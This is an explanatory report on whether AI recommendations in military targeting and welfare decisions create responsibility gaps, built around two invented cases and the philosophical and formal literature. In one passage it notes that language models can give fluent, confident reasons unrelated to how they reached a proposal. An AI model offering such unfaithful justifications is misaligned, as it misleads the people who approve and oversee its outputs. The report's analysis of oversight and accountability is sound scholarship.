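# Responsibility gaps when AI recommendations are treated as tool output rather than decisions

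## How a model's output leads to a human act

Armed forces, welfare agencies, hospitals and banks use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to produce scores, labels, ranked lists and written advice that people then act on. When such an act does harm, the organisation often describes the system as a tool and says a human decided. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to be answerable but no one meets the conditions for being answerable. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether AI recommendations create such gaps, and whether calling the recommendations tool output closes or widens them. Much depends on what happens between the model's output and the harm.

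In this report, an output is whatever a model returns, such as a score, a label, a ranked list or a text. A recommendation is an output that proposes a course of action, or that people use as if it did. A decision is the choice that commits a person or body to an act, though several laws define the word more narrowly. A decision-support system is software that gives information or recommendations to a human who formally makes the decision.

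### Two invented cases

An army officer works a night shift in a targeting cell. Her software combines drone video, intercepted calls and phone locations, and returns a list of buildings. One entry has a map pin, the label "command post", the number 0.87, a proposed munition and three sentences of explanation. She can approve or reject each entry, and has about three minutes for each of the forty in the queue. She approves this one, and an aircraft bombs the building. The command post had left nine days earlier, and a family was living there.

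A caseworker in a city benefits office uses software that compares what claimants declare with payroll and bank records, scores each claim for the risk of overpayment, and drafts letters. One draft would cut a tenant's housing benefit by 40 per cent from the next month. The caseworker can accept it with one click, but to reject it he must write a justification for his team leader. He accepts it. The payroll record belonged to another man with the same name, and the tenant falls behind on the rent and loses the flat.

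### From data to harm

Both chains begin with data prepared by people who will never hear of the family or the tenant. A payroll company supplies records that it compiled for other purposes. For the officer's software, people had to label the military objects in thousands of images, and each label was a small judgement about what counts as a target. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reports that thousands of people helped label and curate data for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme for finding objects in drone footage.

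The developer then trains a model on that data. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels closely enough. The developer decides how close is enough, including how many false alarms to accept for each missed target, so part of the targeting decision can be made before the war. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) notes that people may have to settle general types of target as early as the design stage. The developer's role also continues after delivery. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal scholar who studies military AI, told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that engineers work alongside commanders and constantly update the data, models and interface, usually without adequately testing the new version. She calls this "tinkering", and it means the officer may be using software that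 differs from the version that passed the acceptance tests.

A procurement office chooses the system and accepts its error rate. The deployer (the army, the city) puts it to use and sets the procedure around it, including the threshold above which an entry joins the queue, the length of the queue, and how hard it is for staff to reject a recommendation. Meyer (2024) gives the usual motive, which is to make better use of available data and limit the biases of human decision-making. This is a respectable reason to buy such a system, but it also gives the buyer a reason to discourage staff from overruling it.

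The model then outputs 0.87, a statistical estimate that the building resembles the things that labellers called command posts. Klonowska points out in the Asser Institute's *The calls for ‘human judgement’ in AI warfare are not matched* (2025) that a lawyer might read "confidence" as near-certainty that a target is lawful, whereas a machine-learning confidence score may not even reflect how reliable the system is. Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, records a similar warning from Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross that an output is only ever a technical proxy that supports a legal judgement. Software may detect the shape of a tank, but whether anyone may lawfully attack it at that moment depends on who is near it and what they are doing.

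The display determines how much of this reaches the operator, the person at the screen. A designer can show only the option with the highest probability, or several options with the arguments for and against each, which take longer to read. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher on the panel that Woodcock reports on, favoured the second design because it leaves the operator in a more critical position.

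"Human in the loop" means that a human must approve the system's output before it takes effect. The operator's superior also influences this approval step by setting the pace. Klonowska told the same panel that a user with one hour behaves differently from a user with five. Approval is nominal when the person lacks the time, information or authority to judge the recommendation. Speed is a large part of what armies want from these systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe in *Beyond Targeting* how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people the targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Fewer people now have the chance to notice an error, unless most of those 2,000 did work that had no value as a check.

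After someone approves the recommendation, a pilot or a payments clerk carries it out, and the harm follows. Blanchard and Bruun stress that decision support leads to harm only indirectly, because a false output hurts no one unless a human accepts it and acts on it. This is correct, and it is the factual basis for the claim that a human decided, but it does not establish who along the chain could have caught the mistake.

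Real chains also branch. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe networks in which several support systems and many people pass information to one another, so the input to the officer's software may be a label that other software produced. Moral philosophers have an older name for the resulting difficulty in assigning responsibility, the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the engineers who analysed the case found it hard to blame any one person.

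### Fact, forecast, recommendation or order

Blanchard and Bruun divide what support systems do into describing, forecasting and prescribing, and Nadibaidze and colleagues use nearly the same three types. These are types of function. In practice the display and the procedure can move one and the same output from type to type, and can push it past recommendation altogether. The officer's 0.87 could reach her in any of these forms:

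| The output works as | What the screen shows | What the procedure does |
|---|---|---|
| a fact | "Command post" on the map, with no number | Other units copy the label into their own files |
| a forecast | "87% likely to hold a command post tonight" | An analyst weighs it against other reports |
| a recommendation | "Strike with munition B", with reasons | The officer approves or rejects |
| in effect, an order | The same proposal | Approval takes a click, rejection takes a written defence to a superior |

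The caseworker is already in the bottom row. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) gives evidence that some people in ordinary workplaces are too. It reports interviews with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. The radiologists and physicians treated overruling the software as a normal part of the job, but management staff described a different experience. A recruiting director, whose software formally only advised, said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." The interviews show that colleagues' expectations can make a recommendation the default without any change to the software, though sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is.

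Klonowska instead distinguishes decision-making systems from decision-support systems. In her account, as Woodcock reports it, a decision-making system can connect data processing with the use of force, for instance because it sits inside a weapon. This classification holds whether or not a human is in the loop. The best-known examples are autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. A decision-support system has no such connection and needs a human to turn its output into an act. The distinction also applies in offices. Software that enters a benefit cut directly into the payment system is a decision-making system, while software that only displays its output to a caseworker is a decision-support system.

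A setting can change the wiring, though. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from such cases that configuration, rules of engagement and command can determine a system's class, whatever its intrinsic properties. Klonowska herself told the Asser Institute that some human-operated tools switch to an autonomous mode when an enemy jams communications. Her distinction is most useful when applied to a system's configuration at a given time. It also leaves open how much the human contributes in a support system, which is why Nadibaidze and colleagues warn against taking the word "support" at face value.

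Klonowska reports that armed forces now use language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece, to help develop operational plans. Such a model can return the finding, the reasons, the proposal and a draft of the order together, in fluent prose that sounds equally confident whether the evidence is strong or weak. This looks to the reader like a colleague's finished reasoning, but the stated reasons may have had little to do with how the model arrived at the proposal.

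### Four things called responsibility

"The operator is responsible" can mean at least four things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsible", and *What's my role?* (2024) applies his scheme to safety-critical AI.

In the thinnest sense, being responsible for a harm means helping to cause it. The officer's click helped to cause the family's deaths, and so did the labelling, the threshold and the model itself. *What's my role?* treats causing a harm as generally necessary for moral responsibility, the sense in which someone deserves blame or praise, but never as enough for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) assumes that an AI-enabled system cannot be morally or legally responsible for anything, so any blame falls on people or organisations.

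Having to give an account is a separate matter. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A caseworker who appears before an appeals tribunal is accountable in this sense even if he did nothing wrong. Workers can also end up explaining choices that they never made. In the study by Lee and colleagues, automated systems approved or refused loans and bank staff had to explain the results to customers. One loan officer, facing two very similar applicants with opposite results, could offer only an apology. (A customer at a desk is not quite Bovens's forum, having no power to impose anything, but the duty to explain had plainly landed on someone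 without the choice.)

Liability, finally, is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept punishment for a harm. People can be liable for harm they didn't cause, as when the law makes an employer pay for an employee's error. The four senses can therefore apply to different parties in one case. The city may be liable for the tenant's loss while the caseworker has to account for it, the payroll company was among its causes, and nobody deserves blame.

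### Control and knowledge

Blame has the most demanding conditions of the four. Philosophers usually hold that people are blameworthy if and only if they controlled what they did and knew what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates both conditions with an example. John presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John controlled his finger, but he did not know he was starting a treadmill, so we do not blame him unless his ignorance is itself his fault.

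The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing ties control to being able to affect the outcome by acting differently. By that standard, the case that the officer and the caseworker had control is weaker than it looks, although nobody forced them and each could refuse. The officer could stop any strike on her list, but with three minutes and no second source, she could not reliably tell which one was wrong.

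The knowledge condition is harder to assess. Like John, the officer was mistaken about what she was doing, since she believed she was approving an attack on a command post. Unlike John, she knew that her click would probably kill people and that some entries on any such list are false. Philosophers disagree about how specific foresight has to be. Some require a belief that an event of exactly this kind might follow, while others accept a general belief that someone would or might be harmed. The officer comes much closer to meeting the condition under the more general standard. Philosophers also disagree about whether the person must have the knowledge in mind at the time. Suppose a trainer told the caseworker two years ago that name matches sometimes fail, and he didn't think of the warning that afternoon. He acted in ignorance according to those who require conscious awareness, but those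 who accept dormant belief would say he knew the match could be wrong.

Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not excuse a person who is at fault for it. Holly Smith calls the earlier lapse that causes the ignorance a "benighting act", such as John throwing away the instruction booklet unread. The officer has a weak excuse if she skipped a briefing on the software's known failures, but if the army never held the briefing, her superiors are at fault. Secrecy can also cause ignorance. Judges in several US states used risk scores in sentencing and parole without fully understanding how the software computed them, partly because the algorithm was a company's property. They could still have known that a score they could not examine might be wrong, so their ignorance excuses them less than it first appears to.

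This is the starting point for the argument that, with AI, some harms have nobody who meets both conditions for responsibility. It is also the starting point for the worry about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence against it.

### Two uses of "it is only a tool"

Calling a system only a tool can mean that its user answers for the result. In a March 2026 post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, the American admiral Brad Cooper wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", while AI reduces work that took hours or days to seconds. On this view, the officer using the system makes the decision and answers for it. Whether she deserves blame for it depends on how much control and knowledge she had in those seconds.

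The other claim is that the recommendation is only a tool's output, so there was no decision to which the rules apply. The city makes this claim when the tenant invokes a law on automated decisions and the city replies that the score merely informed a caseworker. A military version of the claim keeps decision-support systems out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the underlying assumption that such systems merely augment human decisions and do not influence them. An organisation can make both claims about the same harm. It can hold the caseworker responsible for the cut because he made the decision, while saying that the rules don't cover the score because it wasn't a decision. Both claims then depend on his click to accept the score, and on the assumption that he was in a position to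 judge what he was accepting.

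## The responsibility gap: the argument and its critics

The philosophers who first argued for a responsibility gap had in mind machines that act without a human approving each step. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the ordinary rule that a manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator by specifying in the manual what it will do. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This rule doesn't cover a machine that keeps learning after delivery. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The lift has no defect, since a system that learns by trial and error must make errors. But the manufacturer could not have predicted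 this error, and nobody in the building was controlling the lift.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine had reasons, though bad ones. Sparrow asks whom we should try for the crime. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could choose wrong targets, and he argues that they are no more responsible for the choices of a system that learns than parents are for the choices of children who have left home. The commander accepted a risk, like a commander who fires artillery knowing that shells can go astray. But shells don't choose their targets, and if the weapon really does, at some point we would be punishing the commander for a choice that someone or something else made. Sparrow holds that we can't punish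 the machine either, because it cannot suffer.

The combined argument runs as follows:

1. Some harms done with machines call for someone to answer for them.
2. A person can fairly answer for a harm only with enough control over it and enough knowledge of it.
3. When a machine learns or chooses for itself, no human has enough of both.
4. The machine cannot answer for anything.
5. So nobody can fairly answer for these harms.

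Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so moral practice and law will have to change. Sparrow concludes that armies should not deploy them, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He accepts that some deaths in any war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically kill without anyone being responsible.

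### When a human approves

Neither author thought that human approval solves the problem. Sparrow accepts that it does for a time, but he expects armies to stop requiring approval because humans are slow and an enemy can attack their communications link to the weapon. He also describes a case that would now count as decision support, in which software interprets a fighter pilot's radar data and displays icons marking each object as friend or foe. The pilot has to act on these icons very quickly. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong, but he doesn't answer.

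Matthias gives a reason for answering no. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places without a senior pathologist. An expert could check every diagnosis, but Matthias replies that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. This is too strong, since the radiologists whom Lee and colleagues interviewed use such software and overrule it as a normal part of the job. His more general condition, that a human cannot supervise a machine that has better information or works too fast to follow, is more useful. The officer, who has three minutes per target, is in that position. The caseworker probably isn't, because a date of birth might have shown him that the payroll record belonged to another man, if his office gave him the time and access to look.

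Much of the original argument does not apply to recommendations. The officer's software need not learn while in use, it has no reasons of its own for bombing the building, and she can reject any entry, even if she can't tell which to reject. A responsibility gap for recommendations therefore has to rest mainly on ignorance, and we can always fairly ask whose fault that ignorance was.

### Five kinds of gap

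Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias and Sparrow described only one gap of at least four. They also hold that gaps can arise with systems that do not learn, which matters for decision support. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), describes a further one, a mismatch between people's desire for retribution and the absence of anyone who deserves it. An approver can do something about some of these gaps but not all:

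| Gap | What is missing | What an approver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Close it, if he or she was able to judge the recommendation |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain to others why he or she acted | Close it, if he or she had reasons besides the output |
| Public accountability | A public body's explanation to a court, parliament or other forum | Explain the approval, but not the threshold, the data or the model |
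| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Fulfil his or her own part only |
| Retribution | A fitting target for the wish to punish | Close it only by deserving blame |

Moral accountability is the everyday expectation that people can explain why they did something. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to her patient because she does not know how the software reached it. Signing the diagnosis does not make her able to explain it. If she has examined the patient and agrees for her own reasons, she can give those, and it matters much less that the model is opaque.

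Public accountability is harder to restore through the approver, because much of the discretion has moved elsewhere. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on research by Zouridis and colleagues on public agencies, where caseworkers used to have wide discretion over individual claims. As agencies automated, much of that discretion passed to the programmers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who supply the data, often in private companies that are not accountable to voters. A caseworker can tell a tribunal why he approved a recommendation, but not why a match of names counts as evidence of overpayment.

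The gap in active responsibility concerns the duties people have before any harm occurs. Some people do not know they have such a duty, like a manager who sincerely believes that a product's side effects are not her responsibility. Others know their duty but cannot fulfill it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention soldiers who know they must use a new weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so, or the capacity to resist pressure from superiors. Adding a person to approve the AI's recommendations could make this gap worse if the developer and the procurement office take less care because they expect that person to catch the errors.

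Danaher argues that the retribution gap is much harder to close than gaps in liability, which a legislature can close by deciding who pays. If the officer who approved the recommendation could not have known that the command post had moved, punishing her would only give the family's relatives a scapegoat. She is still a tempting choice because they want someone to punish and her name is in the log.

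### Blame for putting the system to use

Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, organizes the debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems around three disagreements: whether responsibility gaps exist, whether they are a new moral problem, and whether anyone can close them. She separates easy cases, such as an engineer who programs a weapon to kill civilians, from hard ones in which no human acted intentionally or carelessly, and only the hard ones could be gaps.

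Many critics think that there are few or no hard cases, because someone chose to use the system. Oimann reports that Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer think those who risked the harm or contributed to it can always be held responsible. Johannes Himmelreich and Sven Nyholm are among those who look for the responsible person in the military hierarchy. Nyholm compares a military robot to a child who does some gardening at a parent's request while the parent supervises. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also answers Sparrow by pointing to the chain of command. On this view, a general who put the targeting software into service and allowed three minutes per entry is responsible for the family's deaths.

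Oimann replies that these critics often answer a different question. Those who believe in the gap ask whether a user can fairly be blamed for a particular outcome after it happens. Showing that a developer had duties at the design stage doesn't settle that question. A commander is to blame only if they knew, or should have known, that the action would have a bad outcome of this sort, and other people now shape much of how an autonomous weapon behaves.

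For a target list, the general's knowledge seems easier to establish. If all forty entries scored 0.87 and the scores were accurate frequencies, about five entries would be false, and the general could work that out beforehand. This would not satisfy Matthias, who writes that a statistic such as "97% of elevators" performing near their optimum does not answer the responsibility question, because it does not rule out errors. Yet people are often blamed for harms they foresaw only statistically. A commander who shells the edge of a village does not know which shell will hit a house, and Sparrow himself holds that commander responsible. Careless deployment therefore probably accounts for most of what looks like a gap in decision support. It does not account for the case where a family died even though the army tested the software properly and gave the officer time and a second source.

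Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that AI opens a new gap, arguing that responsibility takes several forms and that people can adapt how they hold one another responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also distinguish several forms of responsibility but reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because each form can fail separately. In the tenant's case, Tigard is right that someone can be made to explain the cut and reverse it, but that doesn't settle who deserves blame.

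### Blaming the machine or the organisation

Tigard also questions the premise that a machine cannot answer for anything. Oimann quotes him as saying that we can restrict what a misbehaving system is allowed to do, or rewrite its code, and that such systems might one day learn from these sanctions. Others have suggested that some AI systems could meet even the mental requirements of a crime. Sparrow, however, argues that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to pity, and that we would owe the machine compensation if we punished it wrongly. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk. Oimann rejects the proposal as a poor description of present technology. It fits software that only ranks buildings even less well, because restricting the list to areas with fresh data is a repair rather than a punishment.

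An organisation is a more plausible candidate for responsibility, especially in cases like the Therac-25, where many people contributed to the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat this problem of many hands as an old source of culpability gaps that AI makes more visible and harder to resolve. Oimann instead distinguishes the problem of many hands from responsibility gaps. She argues that in a typical case of many hands, there is still someone to hold responsible, namely the group, even if it would be unfair to blame any member. She also argues that having many contributors doesn't reduce anyone's share, because there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide.

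The disagreement is about whether a group can be blamed, and Oimann notes that philosophers are divided. Unlike software, a city can explain itself, pay the tenant, change the threshold and dismiss a manager, but it cannot suffer. If the inability to suffer means that a machine cannot be blamed, the same seems to be true of a city, and those who want to blame the city need a different account of blame from Sparrow's. Without one, organisations can still close the gaps in accountability and liability, but the retribution gap would stay open.

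In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of sufficiently high standing volunteers in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machines do. Oimann classes this with practical arrangements that settle who makes amends but do not show that anyone is culpable. Approving an AI recommendation often resembles this arrangement, except that the person approving it is a junior officer or a clerk who had little choice.

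### Whether every such harm needs someone to answer for it

Several critics attack the first premise, though it looks the safest. Peter Königs doubts that gaps are a problem even where they exist. Oimann reports that Patrick Taylor Smith and Dan Saxon point out that war already produces deaths for which nobody answers, with human soldiers and with other complex weapons. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI with a bridge. Engineers agree on a tolerance level, such as withstanding every storm except the kind that comes once in a hundred years. Someone is at fault if the bridge falls in a lesser storm, but perhaps nobody is if it falls in the hundred-year storm, and we accept this because a stronger bridge would have cost too much.

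Matthias had also accepted that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth, working with a twenty-minute signal delay, loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible and that society should bear the loss. The two sides disagree about whether harms from AI are accidents of this kind.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept some gaps in culpability but find the bridge argument close to circular. Engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge requires, but the standard of care for AI is itself in dispute, so nobody can yet use it to show that a death was an accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry that the more easily designers and users can avoid blame, the less reason they have to be careful. Sparrow objects to responsibility gaps on moral grounds, arguing that killing people without anyone being responsible treats them "like vermin" and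 that their relatives are entitled to know who did it and why.

The comparison with bridges would work for decision support if the deployer had published how much error it tolerates. An army could state in advance what share of false entries it accepts, how it measured that share, and how much time it spends reviewing each entry. A strike within those limits might then be a tragic accident, while one outside them would be somebody's fault. Without stated limits, calling the family's death an accident assumes what the army has to prove.

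### A formal definition

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give the gap an exact definition. It rests on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's formulation of the idea that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. A number of agents act once each, in a fixed order, and each knows what the earlier ones did. Let $v_i$ be the action of agent $i$ and let $\gamma$ be the requirement that the outcome should meet, such as "no family is killed". Agent $i$ is responsible if $\gamma$ turns out false and, given what agents 1 to $i-1$ had done, this was true:

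$$\exists v_i\,\forall v_{i+1}\ldots\forall v_n\;\gamma$$

An agent is responsible for a harm if it had an action that would have prevented it whatever the later agents did. A mechanism has a responsibility gap if it can produce a harm for which no agent is responsible in this sense. If two or more agents are responsible for the same harm, Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion.

In both of these cases, a recommender acts first and an approver acts second. In the officer's cell, a strike happens only if the software proposes it and she approves. A hospital might have a similar arrangement, where treatment for a dangerous infection starts only if the software raises an alert and a doctor confirms it.

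| Software | Human | Is the family bombed? | Does the patient go untreated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes | Approves | Yes | No |
| Proposes | Rejects | No | Yes |
| Makes no proposal | Has nothing to approve | No | Yes |

When the family is bombed, the officer is responsible because rejecting the recommendation would have prevented the strike. The recommender is also responsible because there would have been no strike without its proposal. Responsibility is diffused between them, so there is no gap. The same holds for any harm that needs both a recommendation and an approval. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for an artificial agent should probably pass to its owner and manufacturer.

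The hospital mechanism, by contrast, has a responsibility gap. If the software raises an alert and the doctor rejects it, she is responsible for the untreated patient. If it raises no alert, she can do nothing to help, so she isn't responsible. The software isn't responsible either, because the doctor might have rejected an alert, so raising one would not have guaranteed treatment. Jiang and Naumov find the same structure in American clemency, where in many states a prisoner escapes execution only if a board and then the governor both support it. If the board refuses, neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed that the prisoner would live.

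An approver therefore closes the gap for wrongful acts but not for wrongful omissions, unless the approver can also act without a recommendation. If the hospital let doctors start treatment without an alert, the doctor in the last row of the table would have a way to prevent the harm, but perhaps no reason to think of using it.

This definition captures control but leaves out most of the knowledge condition. The officer counts as responsible because she could have rejected the strike, even though she had no way of knowing that she should. A stricter test includes knowledge by requiring a single action that would have worked in every situation she could not tell apart. The officer cannot tell whether the building is a command post or a home. If $\gamma$ is "no family is killed", rejection works in both situations, so she is still responsible. But if her job is to have the building bombed if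 and only if it is a command post, approval fails if it is a home and rejection fails if it is a command post. No action works in both situations, so she is not responsible under the stricter test, and the responsibility gap returns. Whether she could have prevented the deaths therefore depends on whether she was really free to refuse every entry, and an army that buys software to speed up targeting is unlikely to say that she was.

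For two agents, a small table is enough to check for a gap, but long chains are harder to check. Jiang and Naumov prove that, when a formula describes the mechanism, deciding whether the mechanism is free of gaps is $\Pi_3$-complete, so there is no known efficient general method for it. The check is easy with the full table written out, but that table can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

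### The Accountability Horizon

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) offer a theorem on when nobody can assign responsibility properly. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares and set four requirements. Only agents who causally contributed may have a share. No share may exceed the probability with which its holder could foresee the outcome. At least one share must be more than trivial, and the shares must add up to 1.

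They then consider a loop in which humans and AI systems influence one another, and give each AI system two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy measures how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let $\Lambda$ be the lowest product of the two scores among the AI systems in the loop. A lemma states that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above $1-\Lambda$. With $k$ members, the shares then add up to at most $k(1-\Lambda)$, which is less than 1 whenever

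$$\Lambda > 1-\frac{1}{k}$$

In a loop of three with $\Lambda = 0.7$, the shares of responsibility add up to only 0.9, so a tenth belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no audit or oversight board can fix this unless someone reduces the machines' autonomy.

The lemma does not follow from the reasoning given for it, which limits how much information an agent has about the outcome, not how probable the agent can correctly take the outcome to be. If an outcome occurs 95 per cent of the time, a person who knows nothing about the machine can still foresee it with a probability of 0.95. The requirements are also questionable. If an agent's share of responsibility cannot exceed the probability with which they foresaw the outcome, an officer who saw a 13 per cent chance of killing a family could bear at most 13 per cent of the responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with how people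 judge recklessness. And if Oimann is right that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide, the shares need not add up to 1.

Even if the theorem held, it would not cover most advice, because it applies only to feedback loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves give the example of a government whose officials review AI drafts and summaries before acting, where nothing is fed back in the same decision cycle. They count this as governable however autonomous the software is. Their medical example does have a loop, since a physician reviews recommendations and returns updates to the diagnostic model, but its $\Lambda$ is 0.175, far below the threshold of about 0.667. These values are invented, and the 3,000 collectives used to test the theorem are simulated, so the tests show only that the model is internally consistent.

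A support system could come closer to the threshold if its developer kept retraining it on the approvals it receives. But Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest estimating executive autonomy from records of what humans approved and rejected. If a caseworker accepts every draft letter, the software appears by that measure to have almost no autonomy, because it never does anything he would not approve.

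## Tool, adviser or subordinate: three ways to class a recommendation

People who call an AI system only a tool usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Tools do not decide.
2. This recommendation came from a tool.
3. So the person who acted on it decided.
4. So that person answers for what happened.

The argument works well for simple tools such as hammers. It rests on the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for damage unless the machine was defective. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls this the instrumental theory of machine responsibility. Matthias started from the same rule but thought that learning machines fall outside it, whereas the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that it should also hold for AI.

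### Testing the steps

The first step is sound, since a score commits nobody to an act. But a tool can settle an outcome without deciding anything. Suppose the city's software drafts a letter whenever the risk score passes 0.8, and caseworkers accept every draft. The threshold then determines who loses benefit, and somebody chose it. If tools don't decide, the choices built into them belong to people, some of whom work for the developer. According to an article on AIhub, blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the human decisions behind its training, permissions and deployment. Calling the system a mere tool can do the same by directing attention to the last person who used it.

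Whether the recommendation came from a tool depends on the system. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) takes two marks of a tool from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. A tool is bound to a purpose, and people give it meaning by applying it to a problem. The city's matching software fits this description. A general-purpose language model that both drafts benefit letters and summarises case law fits less well, and Schmitz and Bryson note that a few global providers increasingly sell such systems. They conclude that neither "tool" nor "moral subject" fully describes AI in a public agency, and compare it instead with the agency's structure of hierarchy and procedure, which has no moral status of its own. This comparison suits the caseworker's software better because a procedure, unlike a hammer, can restrict the person who applies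 it.

The third step does not follow from the first two. If the tool didn't decide, someone may have decided earlier, like the general who allowed three minutes per entry, or nobody may have considered this case. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) takes up sociologist Bruno Latour's idea, from the debate over guns, that an action belongs to all the people and things that together produced it. It concludes that we have to trace responsibility through all of them, including the people whose judgement is built into the model. This doesn't help much in working out anyone's share, but it does show that if the gun didn't decide, people other than the one holding it may have.

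On the fourth step, a user may have to account for a decision without deserving blame for it, like a nurse who sends a patient home after a faulty thermometer reading she had no reason to doubt. Officials have a further claim to protection. Schmitz and Bryson recall the sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant, who carries out orders as if he agreed with them and, in return, bears little or no blame for acts that follow the rules. The caseworker has given up much of his discretion, since he must justify every rejection. If the city then blames him because he "decided", he loses the protection he was supposed to get in return.

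### From thermometer to lieutenant

People often act on information or advice they did not work out themselves. Whether relying on it excuses their mistakes depends largely on whether they could have checked it, and whether someone else owed them reasons and can take the blame.

| Source | Can the user check it? | Does the source owe reasons? | Can we blame the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Yes, with a second thermometer | No | No, only its maker or whoever maintains it |
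| Map | Yes, but perhaps only on the spot | No, though its publisher can explain the survey | No, only the people who made it |
| Specialist's advice | Rarely, except through a second opinion | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence analyst's report | Partly, by asking about the evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Subordinate's proposal | Usually, since the superior knows the work | Yes | Yes, along with the superior who approves it |
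| AI recommendation | It depends on time and access to the evidence | No, though its text may read like reasons | No, only the people behind it |

The pin on the officer's screen is more like a map symbol than a temperature reading, because another observer might dispute the classification "command post". But she can't visit the building, and she has no analyst to ask which intercepted call the label is based on.

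A patient who follows a specialist's bad advice is rarely to blame, which seems fair because the specialist had a duty to take care and can be held to account. A lieutenant who carelessly proposes a strike is also to blame for it, even if a superior approves the proposal. Some criminal lawyers extend this comparison to AI systems, which they call "digital subordinates". An AI recommendation can be as hard to check as a specialist's advice, but the software, like any other tool, cannot take blame. Its user may therefore lack both the control people usually have over tools and the excuse they have when they rely on advisers.

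Sometimes "subordinate" gets the relationship backwards, and the software works more like a supervisor's standing orders. A participant interviewed by Lee and colleagues described a workplace where someone now comes in once a week to check that staff are properly following the system.

### Text without a speaker

Language models are the hardest to place, because their text resembles what an adviser would write. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, ask whether chatbots can make assertions. We expect people who assert something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain their grounds, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and withdraw it if it proves unsupported. A thermometer does none of this, but Williams and Bayne find that advanced chatbots meet these expectations impressively well, though imperfectly.

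They also report a counterargument by the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn, who hold that a speaker can make assertions only if others can sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a complaints button. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users keep track of its credibility and it responds to their judgement, but losing credibility isn't bad for the thermometer, so they can't sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn say the same of current chatbots. If they are right, a chatbot can produce a good defence of its recommendation with nothing at stake.

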